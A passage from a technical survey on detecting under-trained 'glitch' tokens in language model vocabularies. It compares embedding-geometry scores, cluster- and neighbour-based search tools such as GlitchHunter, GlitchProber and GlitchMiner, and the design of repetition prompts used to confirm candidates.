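' TheNitrome' is near the centroid in one GPT-2 model and far from it in the other, but the tokens ranked around it are of the same kind in both. In GPT-2 small, it is roughly as far from the centroid as a group of control characters and impossible bytes, including C1. In GPT-2 XL, C1 is 3.327 from the centroid and ' TheNitrome' is 3.324. Equal distance from the centroid doesn't prove that two tokens are close to each other, but it suggests that a tester could do better by measuring each token's distance from tokens the model certainly never saw, rather than from the average of the whole vocabulary.

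This is the score that Land and Bartolo use for models with tied embeddings. They take a set $R$ of known unused tokens and average their output embeddings:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} v_i.$$

The score of token $i$ is its cosine distance to that average:

$$c_i = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot u}{\|v_i\|\,\|u\|}.$$

The reference set can consist of padding rows, tokens the developers reserved and named as unused, or the bytes F5 to FF. Suppose two unused tokens have output embeddings (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), so $u$ is (−2, −2). A token at (−1, −1) then scores 0, because it points in the same direction as $u$. A trained token at (2, 1) scores 1.95, close to the maximum of 2.

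The score works only if unused tokens really do share a direction. *To See the Unseen* (2026) has direct measurements of this for Google's Gemma 3 models, which tie their embeddings. It compares the cosine similarities among 99 unused tokens with those among 100 randomly chosen used ones, in the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Gemma 3 model | Mean similarity, unused tokens | Mean similarity, used tokens |
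|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are more alike in every model, but in the larger ones the similarity between any two of them is fairly low. Averaging the reference tokens helps here, because their shared direction survives and their individual differences largely cancel. If $m$ vectors of length 1 have an average similarity $s$ to one another, their mean has length

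$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)s}{m}}.$$

Another unused token with similarity $s$ to each reference token has similarity $s$ divided by this length to their mean. For $s = 0.24$ and $m = 99$, this is 0.48, twice the similarity to a single reference token, so one unused token would be a much poorer reference than the mean of about a hundred.

Land and Bartolo also tried several variants. One replaces cosine distance with the Euclidean distance $\|v_i - u\|$. Two others address a problem they noticed in the first Gemma models, where all the rows of the matrix were very similar. A component that every row shares doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it might hide the differences the score is meant to detect. One variant therefore subtracts the centroid from every row, and the other removes the first principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most.

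For each version of the score, they then counted how many of the lowest-scoring 2% of tokens were confirmed. For Gemma 2B, the counts were 3,161 with the plain cosine score, 3,310 with the centroid subtracted, 2,889 with the principal component removed and 3,052 with Euclidean distance. For GPT-2 Medium, the count was 49 with all four. No version was consistently better, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated than the plain score.

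The main disadvantage is that someone has to supply the reference tokens. If the set includes tokens that the model saw in training, $u$ points in the wrong direction. This can easily happen. Land and Bartolo expected special tokens such as the mask marker to be untrained, but found that these tokens had often appeared in the training data, probably in code and in guides about language models.

### The norm of the input embedding

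For models with separate matrices there is a simpler score, the length of the input embedding:

$$n_i = \|e_i\|.$$

Ranking tokens by the length of their input embeddings requires no reference tokens. If a token is absent from the training data, its embedding either shrinks under weight decay or keeps its initial length, which is usually small, so the candidates are the tokens with the shortest embeddings.

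In recent models the difference in length is large. Zhang and colleagues measured rows that the models had never used, either padding or reserved tokens, and compared them with ordinary tokens:

| Model | Median norm, unused rows | Median norm, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

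In all four models, the thirteen impossible bytes still had their initial norm, and no other byte from the non-English half of the range did. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8's tokenizer on 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages, the only byte values that never appeared were the thirteen impossible ones and three valid but very rare ones. The thirteen are a strict test of the score because the definition of UTF-8 determines the right answer, with no need to guess what was in the training data.

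The unused padding rows could also provide a more principled cut-off than a fixed 2%. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99% of these rows have norms below 0.233, so a token with a norm below that value can't be distinguished by norm alone from one the model never received as input. Zhang and colleagues used this limit to study bytes, but a tester could use it to select candidates.

The norm is much less reliable as a measure of how often a token occurred. In OLMo v1.7, it followed the training counts across their whole range, but Zhang and colleagues found that norms rise with frequency only up to a point, which differs between models, and then fall. Some very common tokens can therefore have shorter embeddings than moderately common ones.

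The shortest rows are not always useful candidates either. The blog post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports about 936 tokens with norms near 2 in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and attributes the low norms to weight decay. These tokens are reserved special tokens and single bytes, most of which the filter would remove. In such a model, the strings that a tester can put into a prompt come later in a ranking from shortest to longest.

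Taken together, the three scores suit different situations:

| Score | Use it for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | A first look at an unfamiliar matrix, reading both ends of the ranking | Odd tokens can be at either end |
| Cosine distance to unused tokens | Tied embeddings, or separate ones without weight decay | Needs reliable reference tokens and is undefined for rows of length zero |
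| Norm of input embedding | Separate embeddings with weight decay or a small initial norm | Tied embeddings, or a large initial norm that never decays |

In models with separate input and output matrices, a tester can compute both the cosine score and the norm. Land and Bartolo expected the norm to be more sensitive, but it led to fewer confirmed tokens in both models where they compared the two, with 53 against 63 for Mistral 7B and 175 against 177 for OLMo v1.7. The comparison probably favours the cosine score, because a token counts as confirmed if the model can't produce it, and production depends directly on the output embedding, which the cosine score uses. The norm measures how well the model has learned a token as input, so it won't flag a control token that often appears in the input but that the model never has to produce.

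### How many candidates turn out to be under-trained

Land and Bartolo prompt the model to repeat each candidate, and they count it as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. In OLMo v1.7, every token with a very low score was confirmed, and the share fell as the scores rose. Across models, the share of candidates that they confirmed varied enormously:

| Model | Embeddings | Confirmed | Share | Example |
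|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Tied | 49 of 999 | 5% | 'InstoreAndOnline' |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 67 of 999 | 7% | ' RandomRedditor' |
| Phi-2 | Separate | 103 of 999 | 10% | 'DragonMagazine' |
| GPT-J | Separate | 200 of 999 | 20% | ' attRot' |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Separate | 10 of 993 | 1% | 'FFIRMED' |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Separate | 178 of 993 | 18% | 'medscimonit' |
| Llama 3 8B | Separate | 556 of 2,540 | 22% | 'krvldkf' |
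| Llama 3 70B | Separate | 462 of 2,540 | 18% | 'ilmaktadir' |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Separate | 2,450 of 2,966 | 83% | ' ForCanBeConvertedToF' |
| Command R | Tied | 306 of 5,012 | 6% | 'AddLanguageSpecificText' |
| Command R+ | Tied | 75 of 5,012 | 1% | 'tocguid' |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 3,161 of 5,117 | 62% | 'ICTOGRAM' |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 800 of 5,117 | 16% | 'EnglishChoose' |

(The figure for OLMo is 178 in this comparison and 175 elsewhere in the same paper.)

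The share depends on how many under-trained tokens a model has as well as how well the scores rank them, so it isn't a success rate for the scores. The tester always takes the lowest 2% of tokens. If a model has only ten under-trained tokens, at least 98% of about a thousand candidates must be normal, even with a perfect ranking. GPT-NeoX seems to be such a case. Its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same collection of text, the Pile, so few tokens went unused. OLMo has the same tokenizer but different training data, and it has almost eighteen times as many confirmed tokens.

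The 2% limit is probably too strict for Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2B. Most of their candidates fail, and there is no reason to think the failures stop at the cut-off. Alibaba built Qwen's vocabulary by extending an OpenAI tokenizer that already had about 100,000 tokens, and the additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that never occur in normal text. A tester of such a model should continue down the ranking until the share of confirmed failures drops. Plotting the scores can help, since most models' plots have a separate peak near zero that contains the under-trained tokens.

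The larger model of a family usually has fewer confirmed tokens, as with Gemma, Command R and Llama 3. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, the larger model has more. Llama 2, for example, has 20 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 32 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The table isn't enough to explain either pattern, because models within a family can also differ in training data and training length.

### Short rows, hubs and confirmed tokens

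The odd tokens have so far been described in three ways: they are hubs, they have short embeddings, and models fail to produce them. If these properties always coincided, any one of them could serve as the score. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) tested the extent to which they coincide in the input embeddings of models from GPT-2 to Kimi K3.

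The link between short rows and hubs is mostly geometric. Suppose most embeddings have length 1 and point in widely different directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two of them are nearly at right angles, so they are about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. A token close to the origin is only about 1 away from each of them, so it is closer to every ordinary token than ordinary tokens are to one another.

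In Qwen3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the rows contains the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the other rows. Quemy found this while working on a different problem, estimating how many independent directions the embeddings occupy. The usual estimators compare the distances from a token to its nearest few neighbours. If these neighbours are all short rows, the distances are nearly equal and the estimate is far too high. For Qwen3.8-27B, removing the shortest tenth lowered one estimate from 754 to 74, while removing a random tenth raised it to 804. Removing the shortest tenth lowered the same estimate by at least 41% in eight of eleven models.

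The three models with tied embeddings were not among the eight. They have no rows much shorter than the rest:

| Model | Embeddings | Rows under half the median norm | Correlation of norm with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tied | 0 | −0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Tied | 0 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tied | 0 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Separate | 379 | +0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | Separate | 1,208 | +0.50 |
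| GLM-4.7 | Separate | 1,599 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Separate | 3,924 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Separate | 1,235 | −0.29 |

Gemma 4 and GPT-2 small are good evidence for the rule against using the norm on tied models. In Gemma 4, all embedding rows have the same norm by design, so the norm can't rank tokens. In GPT-2 small, the shortest rows tend to belong to frequent tokens, so a tester who chose them would mostly be testing common words.

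DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more worrying. Its matrices are separate, so the norm should work, but its shortest rows also tend to be frequent tokens. The correlations are rough because Quemy counted frequencies in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contains less than half of DeepSeek's vocabulary. The very shortest rows could still include untrained tokens. But the result is reason enough to look through the top of a ranking by norm before testing its tokens in prompts, and to switch to the cosine score if the top is full of ordinary words.

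Quemy took the tokens that Land and Bartolo's method had confirmed and counted those whose embedding norms were in the lowest tenth. For Pythia 6.9B, all 36 were, but Quemy points out that this proves little because the method had used the norm to choose the candidates. The GPT-2 result is more informative because those candidates were chosen by a cosine score. Of the 97 confirmed tokens, 50 were in the lowest tenth, about five times as many as expected by chance. Norm is therefore somewhat useful for finding these tokens even in a tied model, but a tester who tested only that tenth would miss nearly half of them.

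Further from the extremes, the two rankings for GPT-2 hardly agree. The low end of the cosine ranking shared only 6% of its tokens with the shortest tenth, which is less than chance. However, Quemy describes the cosine score as the distance to the average row, whereas Land and Bartolo define it as the distance to the average of known unused tokens. If the comparison used the wrong average, the 6% means little. The 50 of 97 would still hold, because that count depends on which tokens the model failed to produce.

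Most short rows have also been trained. An untrained row keeps its initial direction, even under weight decay. For two small Pythia models, Quemy compared the shortest tenth of rows with their initial values and found an average cosine similarity of 0.02, so their directions had changed completely. Training had moved them as much as any other row. Only the most extreme short rows, such as padding rows, are known to be untrained. The shortest tenth of a vocabulary therefore describes a hub well but is much too large to serve as a list of candidates.

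### Candidates in code models

Variable and function names are an obvious source of odd tokens, since a single project can repeat a long name thousands of times. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) used geometric scores to see what kinds of tokens end up under-trained in three code models. They plotted each token by its cosine and Euclidean distances from known unused tokens, then ranked the tokens by distance from the origin. Euclidean distance can dominate this combined score unless the tester rescales it, because it has no upper limit and cosine distance can't exceed 2.

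The lowest 2% looked very different from model to model:

| Kind of token | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | CodeGemma 7B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin words or characters | 92.9% | 60.9% | 2.6% |
| Names of variables or functions | 0.1% | 1.2% | 44.0% |
| Punctuation | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| Other words in Latin letters, including capitals | 2.2% | 10.7% | 33.3% |

Qwen and CodeGemma have large vocabularies that cover many languages, and most of their candidates are pieces of text in scripts that rarely appear in code. StarCoder2's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens is mostly devoted to code, so its candidates are mostly fragments of particular projects. These figures describe candidates that had not yet been tested in prompts.

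Chizhov and colleagues then tried to prevent such tokens, which amounts to an experiment on where they come from. They trained small models of 100 million parameters on the same data with different tokenizers. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the pair with the highest frequency $F$. Their best alternative merges the pair with the highest value of

$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L,$$

where $R$ is the number of code repositories that contain the pair and $L$ is the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in one repository gets a value of zero, because $\log 1 = 0$. A pair that occurs 500 times across 100 repositories and five languages gets about 11,500.

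With the ordinary tokenizer, 640 of the 646 tokens in the lowest 2% failed the repetition test, compared with 44 with the alternative. The training data and vocabulary size were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of merges. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between finished models from different developers, although the models in this test are very small.

The reference set for each of these models was three reserved tokens that never appeared in training. Because the models tie the two matrices, the output gradient must have moved the embeddings of all three, although Chizhov and colleagues write that these embeddings don't change during training. The score therefore relies on them moving in the same direction as the embeddings of the other absent tokens.

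The figure of 640 is almost certainly too low, since nearly every token they tested failed. Another experiment gives some idea of the problem's extent. They removed tokens from the ordinary vocabulary one by one, lowest scores first, and measured how compactly the tokenizer could still encode new code. Removing the first 2,000 tokens, about 6% of the vocabulary, made no difference, whereas removing as few as 100 did with the alternative tokenizers. The under-trained tokens left in the alternative vocabularies were mostly unavoidable leftovers of longer words, such as 'OOLEAN' from "BOOLEAN" and 'trieve' from "retrieve".

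## Searching by clusters and neighbours

A ranking fixes the order of testing before testing begins. If the fortieth token turns out to be a glitch token, the tester still moves on to the forty-first, even if a dozen of the glitch token's close neighbours in embedding space are thousands of places further down the list. A search uses the results so far to choose what to test next. This saves prompts only if the neighbours of a glitch token are more likely than other tokens to be glitch tokens themselves.

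Li and colleagues concluded that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space after testing the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B Chat and plotting its token embeddings in two dimensions. Most of the tokens that failed the test lay close together. The plot doesn't explain why, but language may be part of the reason. In this model, 45.6% of glitch tokens contain characters outside the basic English set, as in 'réalis', and words from one language tend to have nearby embeddings whether or not the model can repeat them. The reason hardly matters for a search, as long as the neighbours of glitch tokens do fail more often than other tokens.

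### How GlitchHunter works

Li and colleagues' search program, GlitchHunter, first turns the embedding matrix into a graph. Every token is a point in the graph, and an edge connects two tokens if either is among the other's 50 nearest neighbours. The edge from token $i$ to token $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\rho_i$ is the distance from token $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from token $i$ to its $k$ neighbours add up to $\log_2 k$, which is about 5.6 for $k = 50$.

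Suppose a token has only four neighbours, at distances 1, 2, 2 and 3. The weights must add up to $\log_2 4 = 2$, and they come to 1, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17. Multiplying all four distances by ten, or adding five to each, would not change the weights. The graph therefore records which tokens are close relative to the other tokens around them. It loses most of the information about distance from the origin or the centroid, which the geometric scores depend on.

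The next step is to run the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a graph into clusters whose members are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest. It starts with every token in its own cluster, moves tokens between clusters as long as this improves the division, then treats each cluster as a single point and repeats. Higher values of a setting called the resolution give more clusters. Li and colleagues set it to 75.

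GlitchHunter then draws a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster and asks the model to repeat them. If the model fails on enough of the sample, GlitchHunter keeps the whole cluster, including the untested tokens; otherwise it discards the cluster. It builds a new graph from the remaining tokens, clusters them again, and continues until a round removes nothing.

The published algorithm keeps a cluster if the share of failures in its sample is at least $r$, and Li and colleagues set $r$ to 0. Every cluster meets that threshold, so the algorithm would keep them all, stop after one round and return the entire vocabulary. Their results rule that out, so the program presumably requires at least one failure in the sample.

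Here is one round on an invented vocabulary of 20 tokens, with four neighbours per token instead of 50. Suppose each token's four nearest neighbours are the other members of its group. The graph then falls into four separate pieces, and the Leiden algorithm returns them as clusters:

| Cluster | Members | Glitch tokens (unknown to the tester) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | ' cat', ' dog', ' cow', ' pig', ' hen' | None |
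| Numbers | ' one', ' two', ' six', ' ten', ' zxq' | ' zxq' |
| Code names | 'getId', 'setId', 'IdQv', 'rsIdx', 'uvIdt' | 'IdQv', 'rsIdx', 'uvIdt' |
| Junk | 'qzzt', 'vvxk', 'jqpw', 'xxgf', 'kzwv' | All five |

Five per cent of five tokens is less than one, so the program samples one token from each cluster, say ' cow', ' six', 'rsIdx' and 'qzzt'. The model repeats ' cow' and ' six' correctly, so the program discards the animal and number clusters, along with the glitch token ' zxq'. The model fails to repeat the other two samples, so their clusters stay. Four prompts have reduced 20 tokens to ten, of which only 'getId' and 'setId' are normal. If the next round puts those two in a cluster of their own, a single prompt removes both. Every remaining token is then a glitch token, so every later sample fails and the search ends. It has found eight of the nine glitch tokens and flagged no normal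 ones, but it misses ' zxq' because it never returns to discarded tokens.

### Why it is precise and what it misses

The precision of a search is the share of its reported tokens that are glitch tokens, and its recall is the share of all glitch tokens that it reports. GlitchHunter's stopping rule favours precision. A cluster made up entirely of glitch tokens always produces a failure, so it is never removed, while a mixed cluster may be removed in any round. The search ends only when every cluster survives the same round. If 50 small clusters remain, a tenth of the tokens in each are normal, and the program samples one token per cluster, the chance that all 50 survive is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The search will therefore nearly always continue until few normal tokens remain.

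Sampling lowers recall. Each glitch token has a 5% chance of being in its cluster's sample, so a large cluster with $g$ glitch tokens has a probability of about $0.95^g$ of being discarded because none of them was sampled. That probability is 95% for a single glitch token among ordinary words, 81% for four and 5% for sixty. The glitch tokens that GlitchHunter misses are therefore mostly those with normal neighbours.

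Li and colleagues evaluated it on eight open models. These were two sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 2, two versions of the Chinese-English model ChatGLM, Mistral 7B, and Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from Llama. They compared it with three simpler methods. The first labels a random half of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, and the second does the same but removes common English words. The third uses k-means to group the tokens into 50 clusters and labels the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space as glitch tokens.

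| Method | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 3.2% | 39.3% |
| Random half without common words | 7.3% | 30.5% |
| k-means | 30.1% | 24.4% |
| GlitchHunter | 99.4% | 63.2% |

GlitchHunter's precision was 100% on seven models and 95.5% on ChatGLM2-6B, where about 170 of the tokens it flagged were normal. Its recall ranged from 45% on ChatGLM-6B to 80% on Vicuna. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it missed about 800 of 2,300 glitch tokens.

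The random baseline is weaker than it should be, because a random half of the vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens, not 39%. Drawing tokens with replacement would give the lower figure, since some tokens would be picked repeatedly and the expected share of the vocabulary drawn would be $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39.3%. More importantly, none of the three baselines tests the tokens it labels. Prompting the model with a random half of the vocabulary and keeping only the tokens it failed on would give 100% precision and about 50% recall.

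GlitchHunter processed an average of 0.54 million tokens of text per model, while testing the whole vocabulary took 2.03 million. The full test used 33 to 40 tokens of text per vocabulary entry, about enough for one prompt and its answer, so GlitchHunter probably tested about 27% of the vocabulary. Testing a random 27% would find about 27% of the glitch tokens, but GlitchHunter found 63%. By this estimate, clustering more than doubled the number of glitch tokens found per prompt compared with random testing.

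GlitchHunter saved slightly less time than Li and colleagues claim. They give average times of 72 minutes 41 seconds for GlitchHunter and 364 minutes 54 seconds for the sweep, a saving of 80%. But the GlitchHunter times they list for the eight models average 82 minutes 41 seconds, so the saving is 77%.

It is also odd that GlitchHunter tested as much as 27%, when each round samples only 5% of what remains. Either the search takes many rounds, or the program ends by testing every remaining token, a step the published algorithm doesn't include. A final test would explain the perfect precision on seven models, but not the false alarms on ChatGLM2-6B.

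The k-means result may be more useful to a tester who can run only a limited number of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the chosen cluster had about 665 tokens, 143 of which were glitch tokens. GlitchHunter found 206 glitch tokens, but the token counts imply that it took about 14,500 tests. Testing only the cluster would have found about 70% as many glitch tokens with under 5% of the prompts.

The k-means method did equally well on GPT-2 XL, even though Rumbelow and Watkins found that model's odd tokens far from the centroid. Li and colleagues may mean a different centre, such as the origin. Their recall figures imply exactly 349 glitch tokens in both GPT-2 models, which suggests that they used one list for both instead of testing each model separately.

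### GlitchProber reads activations

A token whose embedding is in an ordinary position can still disrupt processing deeper in the model. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Llama 2 7B Chat by recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The activations for glitch tokens and normal tokens differed most in the last 13 of the model's 32 layers (layers 19 to 31, counting from zero).

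Their detector, GlitchProber, works as follows:

1. Draw a random 10% of the vocabulary and ask the model to repeat each token.
2. Record the model's activations for these tokens in a set of later layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2). They include the attention patterns, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, and two sets of values from the part of each layer that processes every position separately.
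3. Reduce the recorded values for each token to 75 numbers, their first 75 principal components.
4. Train a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups, to separate the failures from the rest.
5. Run the model once on each remaining token, classify the activations, and give the repetition test only to the tokens that the classifier flags.

Running the classifier first saves computation because it needs only one pass through the model, while a full repetition test makes the model write about twenty tokens. Only the tokens it flags then go through the repetition test. Precision is 100% by construction, because that same test defines a glitch token. The classifier alone is much less precise. The published scores with and without the final test imply that about half of the tokens it flags in Llama 2 are glitch tokens, and about three in ten in Gemma 2B, compared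 with 20% and 11% of their whole vocabularies.

Zhang and colleagues also ran GlitchHunter on the same five models:

| Model | Glitch tokens | GlitchHunter recall | GlitchProber recall | GlitchHunter minutes | GlitchProber minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6,425 | 30% | 69% | 74 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2,779 | 44% | 67% | 64 | 43 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 30,700 | 13% | 63% | 721 | 93 |
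| Gemma 2B | 27,960 | 12% | 62% | 681 | 97 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 8,106 | 33% | 60% | 825 | 141 |

(The paper has 14% and 11% for GlitchHunter on Qwen and Gemma, but it seems to have swapped the two models' totals.)

GlitchProber was faster and found more tokens in every model. The gap was widest for Qwen and Gemma, which have by far the largest vocabularies of the five. A full sweep took 1,610 minutes on average, but it included spelling and length tests that GlitchProber doesn't use, so GlitchProber would save less time against a repetition-only sweep.

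Under Zhang and colleagues' test, GlitchHunter found 1,955 glitch tokens in Llama 2, up from about 1,494 in its own evaluation. Its recall still fell to less than half of the original 65%, because the new test raised the total number of glitch tokens from roughly 2,300 to 6,425. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) tested the same model's vocabulary with another repetition prompt, after removing 229 tokens that can't be tested properly, and counted 4,743. Because recall depends on the test used to identify glitch tokens, it isn't safe to compare it across papers.

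The comparison with GlitchHunter can't show whether the activations contain information that the embeddings lack, because GlitchProber also has the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of activations but didn't train the same classifier on the embeddings. If a classifier trained on the embeddings did nearly as well, most of the gain would come from the labels.

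The results for larger samples are also hard to interpret. On Llama 2, recall rises from 69% with a 10% sample to 78% with a 70% sample. But testing 70% of the vocabulary directly should find about 70% of the glitch tokens before the classifier is used. Either the classifier finds only a quarter of the rest, and so gets much worse with more training data, or the recall figures exclude the sampled tokens.

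### GlitchMiner moves from neighbour to neighbour

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, need no labelled sample. They assume that a model is uncertain when it tries to repeat a glitch token, and they measure the uncertainty by entropy. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$, supply the beginning of the answer up to the opening quotation mark, and take the probability $p(v)$ that the model gives to each token $v$ in the next place:

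$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v).$$

The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token and about 4.6 if it spreads the probability evenly over a hundred tokens.

Measuring the entropy for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner measures it for one token, the pivot $c$, and estimates it for nearby tokens from the gradient of the entropy with respect to the pivot's embedding:

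$$\hat{H}(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c).$$

For example, take a pivot at (6, 7) with entropy 3 and gradient (−0.2, 0.1). A neighbour at (5, 8) has an estimated entropy of 3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.3, and a neighbour at (7, 6) has 2.7, so GlitchMiner prefers the first. Position matters because the estimate assumes that entropy changes linearly, which is reasonable only over short distances.

GlitchMiner takes the 32 untested tokens nearest the pivot, estimates their entropies and tests the eight with the highest estimates. The one with the highest measured entropy becomes the next pivot. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model's most likely next token is wrong for all three of Wu and colleagues' prompts.

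GlitchMiner's assumption that glitch tokens make a model uncertain won't always hold. ChatGPT consistently read ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as "distribute", and when a model makes such a mistake confidently, its predictions have low entropy. GlitchMiner can still test a token like this if it is one of the better candidates in its neighbourhood, but the entropy estimate will make it less likely to be selected.

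Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's method, which they describe as ranking by norm, on ten models. The table gives the number of glitch tokens among the first 1,000 and 2,000 tokens that each method selected:

| Model | Norm, 1,000 | GlitchMiner, 1,000 | Norm, 2,000 | GlitchMiner, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
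| Mistral 7B | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 393 | 396 | 496 | 516 |
| Average of all ten | 554 | 612 | 886 | 980 |

After 2,000 tokens, GlitchMiner had found 10.7% more glitch tokens on average than a ranking by embedding norm, which never runs the model. Almost four-fifths of the difference comes from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, and the gain on the other seven models together is under 3%. The ranking found about 90% as many glitch tokens as GlitchMiner, which uses the model's uncertainty to search. This is better evidence that a token's position in embedding space helps identify glitch tokens than anything in the GlitchHunter papers. The baseline may even be too weak, because it uses the norm for the Gemma 2 models, which tie their embeddings. Land and Bartolo recommend cosine distance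 to unused tokens for such models.

On Mistral, GlitchMiner's search was worth the extra effort after the first thousand tokens. Its second thousand added 83 glitch tokens, while the second thousand in the norm ranking added only 20. A sensible compromise would be to test tokens in order of their geometric score until failures become rare, then search the neighbourhoods of the confirmed glitch tokens.

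Wu and colleagues also tested variations of GlitchMiner's search. Larger neighbourhoods generally led to fewer glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens, and removing the restriction to neighbours led to far fewer. Starting from a random token instead of the one with the shortest embedding made little difference. GlitchMiner therefore depends on which tokens are near one another, but it doesn't need to start in an unusual region.

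Wu and colleagues' result for GlitchHunter is much harder to believe. They found an average of only 41 glitch tokens in its first 1,000, although Li and colleagues reported nearly perfect precision. GlitchHunter returns an unranked set of tokens, and Wu and colleagues don't say how they ordered it when they describe the comparison. If they counted the tokens that GlitchHunter tests while searching, a low number is to be expected, because its early samples come from the whole vocabulary. The stricter definition of a glitch token would lower the number further.

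### Newer detectors

The latest detectors make less use of position. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which varies the wording of the repetition, spelling and length questions, and reports that it outperforms existing detection methods. In their later work on repairing glitch tokens, Tang and colleagues used GlitchQuiz's three tasks for full sweeps, without a search. Fan and colleagues swept Llama 2 in the same way with one task. Both groups needed complete lists because they wanted to repair the tokens, and a search that misses a third of them would have left those unrepaired.

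## Turning a candidate token into a test prompt and judging the answer

Published counts of glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat differ almost threefold because each group of researchers used its own prompts and rules for judging the answers, so a count means little without a description of the test.

### Checking that the token reaches the model

When a tester types a token's text into a prompt, the tokenizer may encode it as different tokens. Converting the token to text and back only checks how the text is encoded on its own. Neighbouring characters in a prompt can change the encoding, so the tester should encode the whole prompt and look for the token's ID in the result.

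Spaces cause many of the problems. The token ' SolidGoldMagikarp' begins with a space, which has to go inside the quotation marks. But Land and Bartolo point out that adding a space before a token that starts with a punctuation mark, such as '$PostalCodesNL' in OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, changes how the tokenizer splits the text. Such tokens can also partly merge with an opening quotation mark.

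A less obvious problem is that GPT-2's tokenizer splits off the endings of English contractions first, so it treats a single quotation mark followed by "re" as the end of a word like "they're". If a line begins with 'reportprint' in single quotation marks, the tokenizer produces "'re" and then pieces of "portprint", and the model never receives the token 'reportprint'. The same happens to strings that begin with "s", "t", "m", "d", "ll" or "ve". Using double quotation marks or putting a space before the single one avoids the problem.

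With an open model, the tester can also bypass the tokenizer and insert the token's number directly. This guarantees that the model receives the token, but the result matters to ordinary users only if they could type text that produces the same token.

### Asking for the string back

The simplest test is to ask the model to repeat the string. Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve templates, such as "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?", which combine six wordings with single and double quotation marks. They ran these mostly on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and set the temperature to 0 so that the model should always write its most probable token.

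Although the request was simple, all but two tokens got more than one answer across the twelve templates, so a single template would have revealed only one of their possible answers. The exceptions were ' Dragonbound', which always produced "Deity", and 'rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint', which always produced a shortened version of itself.

The templates suit only models that follow instructions. GPT-2 and GPT-J almost never repeated an anomalous token in response to them, as expected of models that only continue a text. GPT-2 XL occasionally claimed to be the most powerful being in the world. Rumbelow and Watkins don't report what it wrote when the templates contained ordinary words, so the anomalous tokens may not have caused this claim.

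A correct answer can also be misleading, because a model can build the right string from shorter tokens without producing the candidate token, and the text looks the same either way. If the output tokens are visible, the tester should compare them as well as the text.

### Copying from three examples

For GPT-2 and GPT-J, Rumbelow and Watkins replaced the request with three examples of copying:

```
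'Turntable' > 'Turntable'
' expectation' > ' expectation'
'215' > '215'
'EStreamFrame' >
```

The examples include a capital letter, a leading space and a number, so the pattern doesn't suggest that only one kind of string belongs there. But each line starts with a single quotation mark, so GPT-2's tokenizer would break up 'reportprint' in this format.

To judge a single candidate, it helps to turn the copying results given earlier into failure rates:

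| Model | Anomalous tokens failed | Ordinary words failed | Nonsense strings failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 79% | 18% | 11% |
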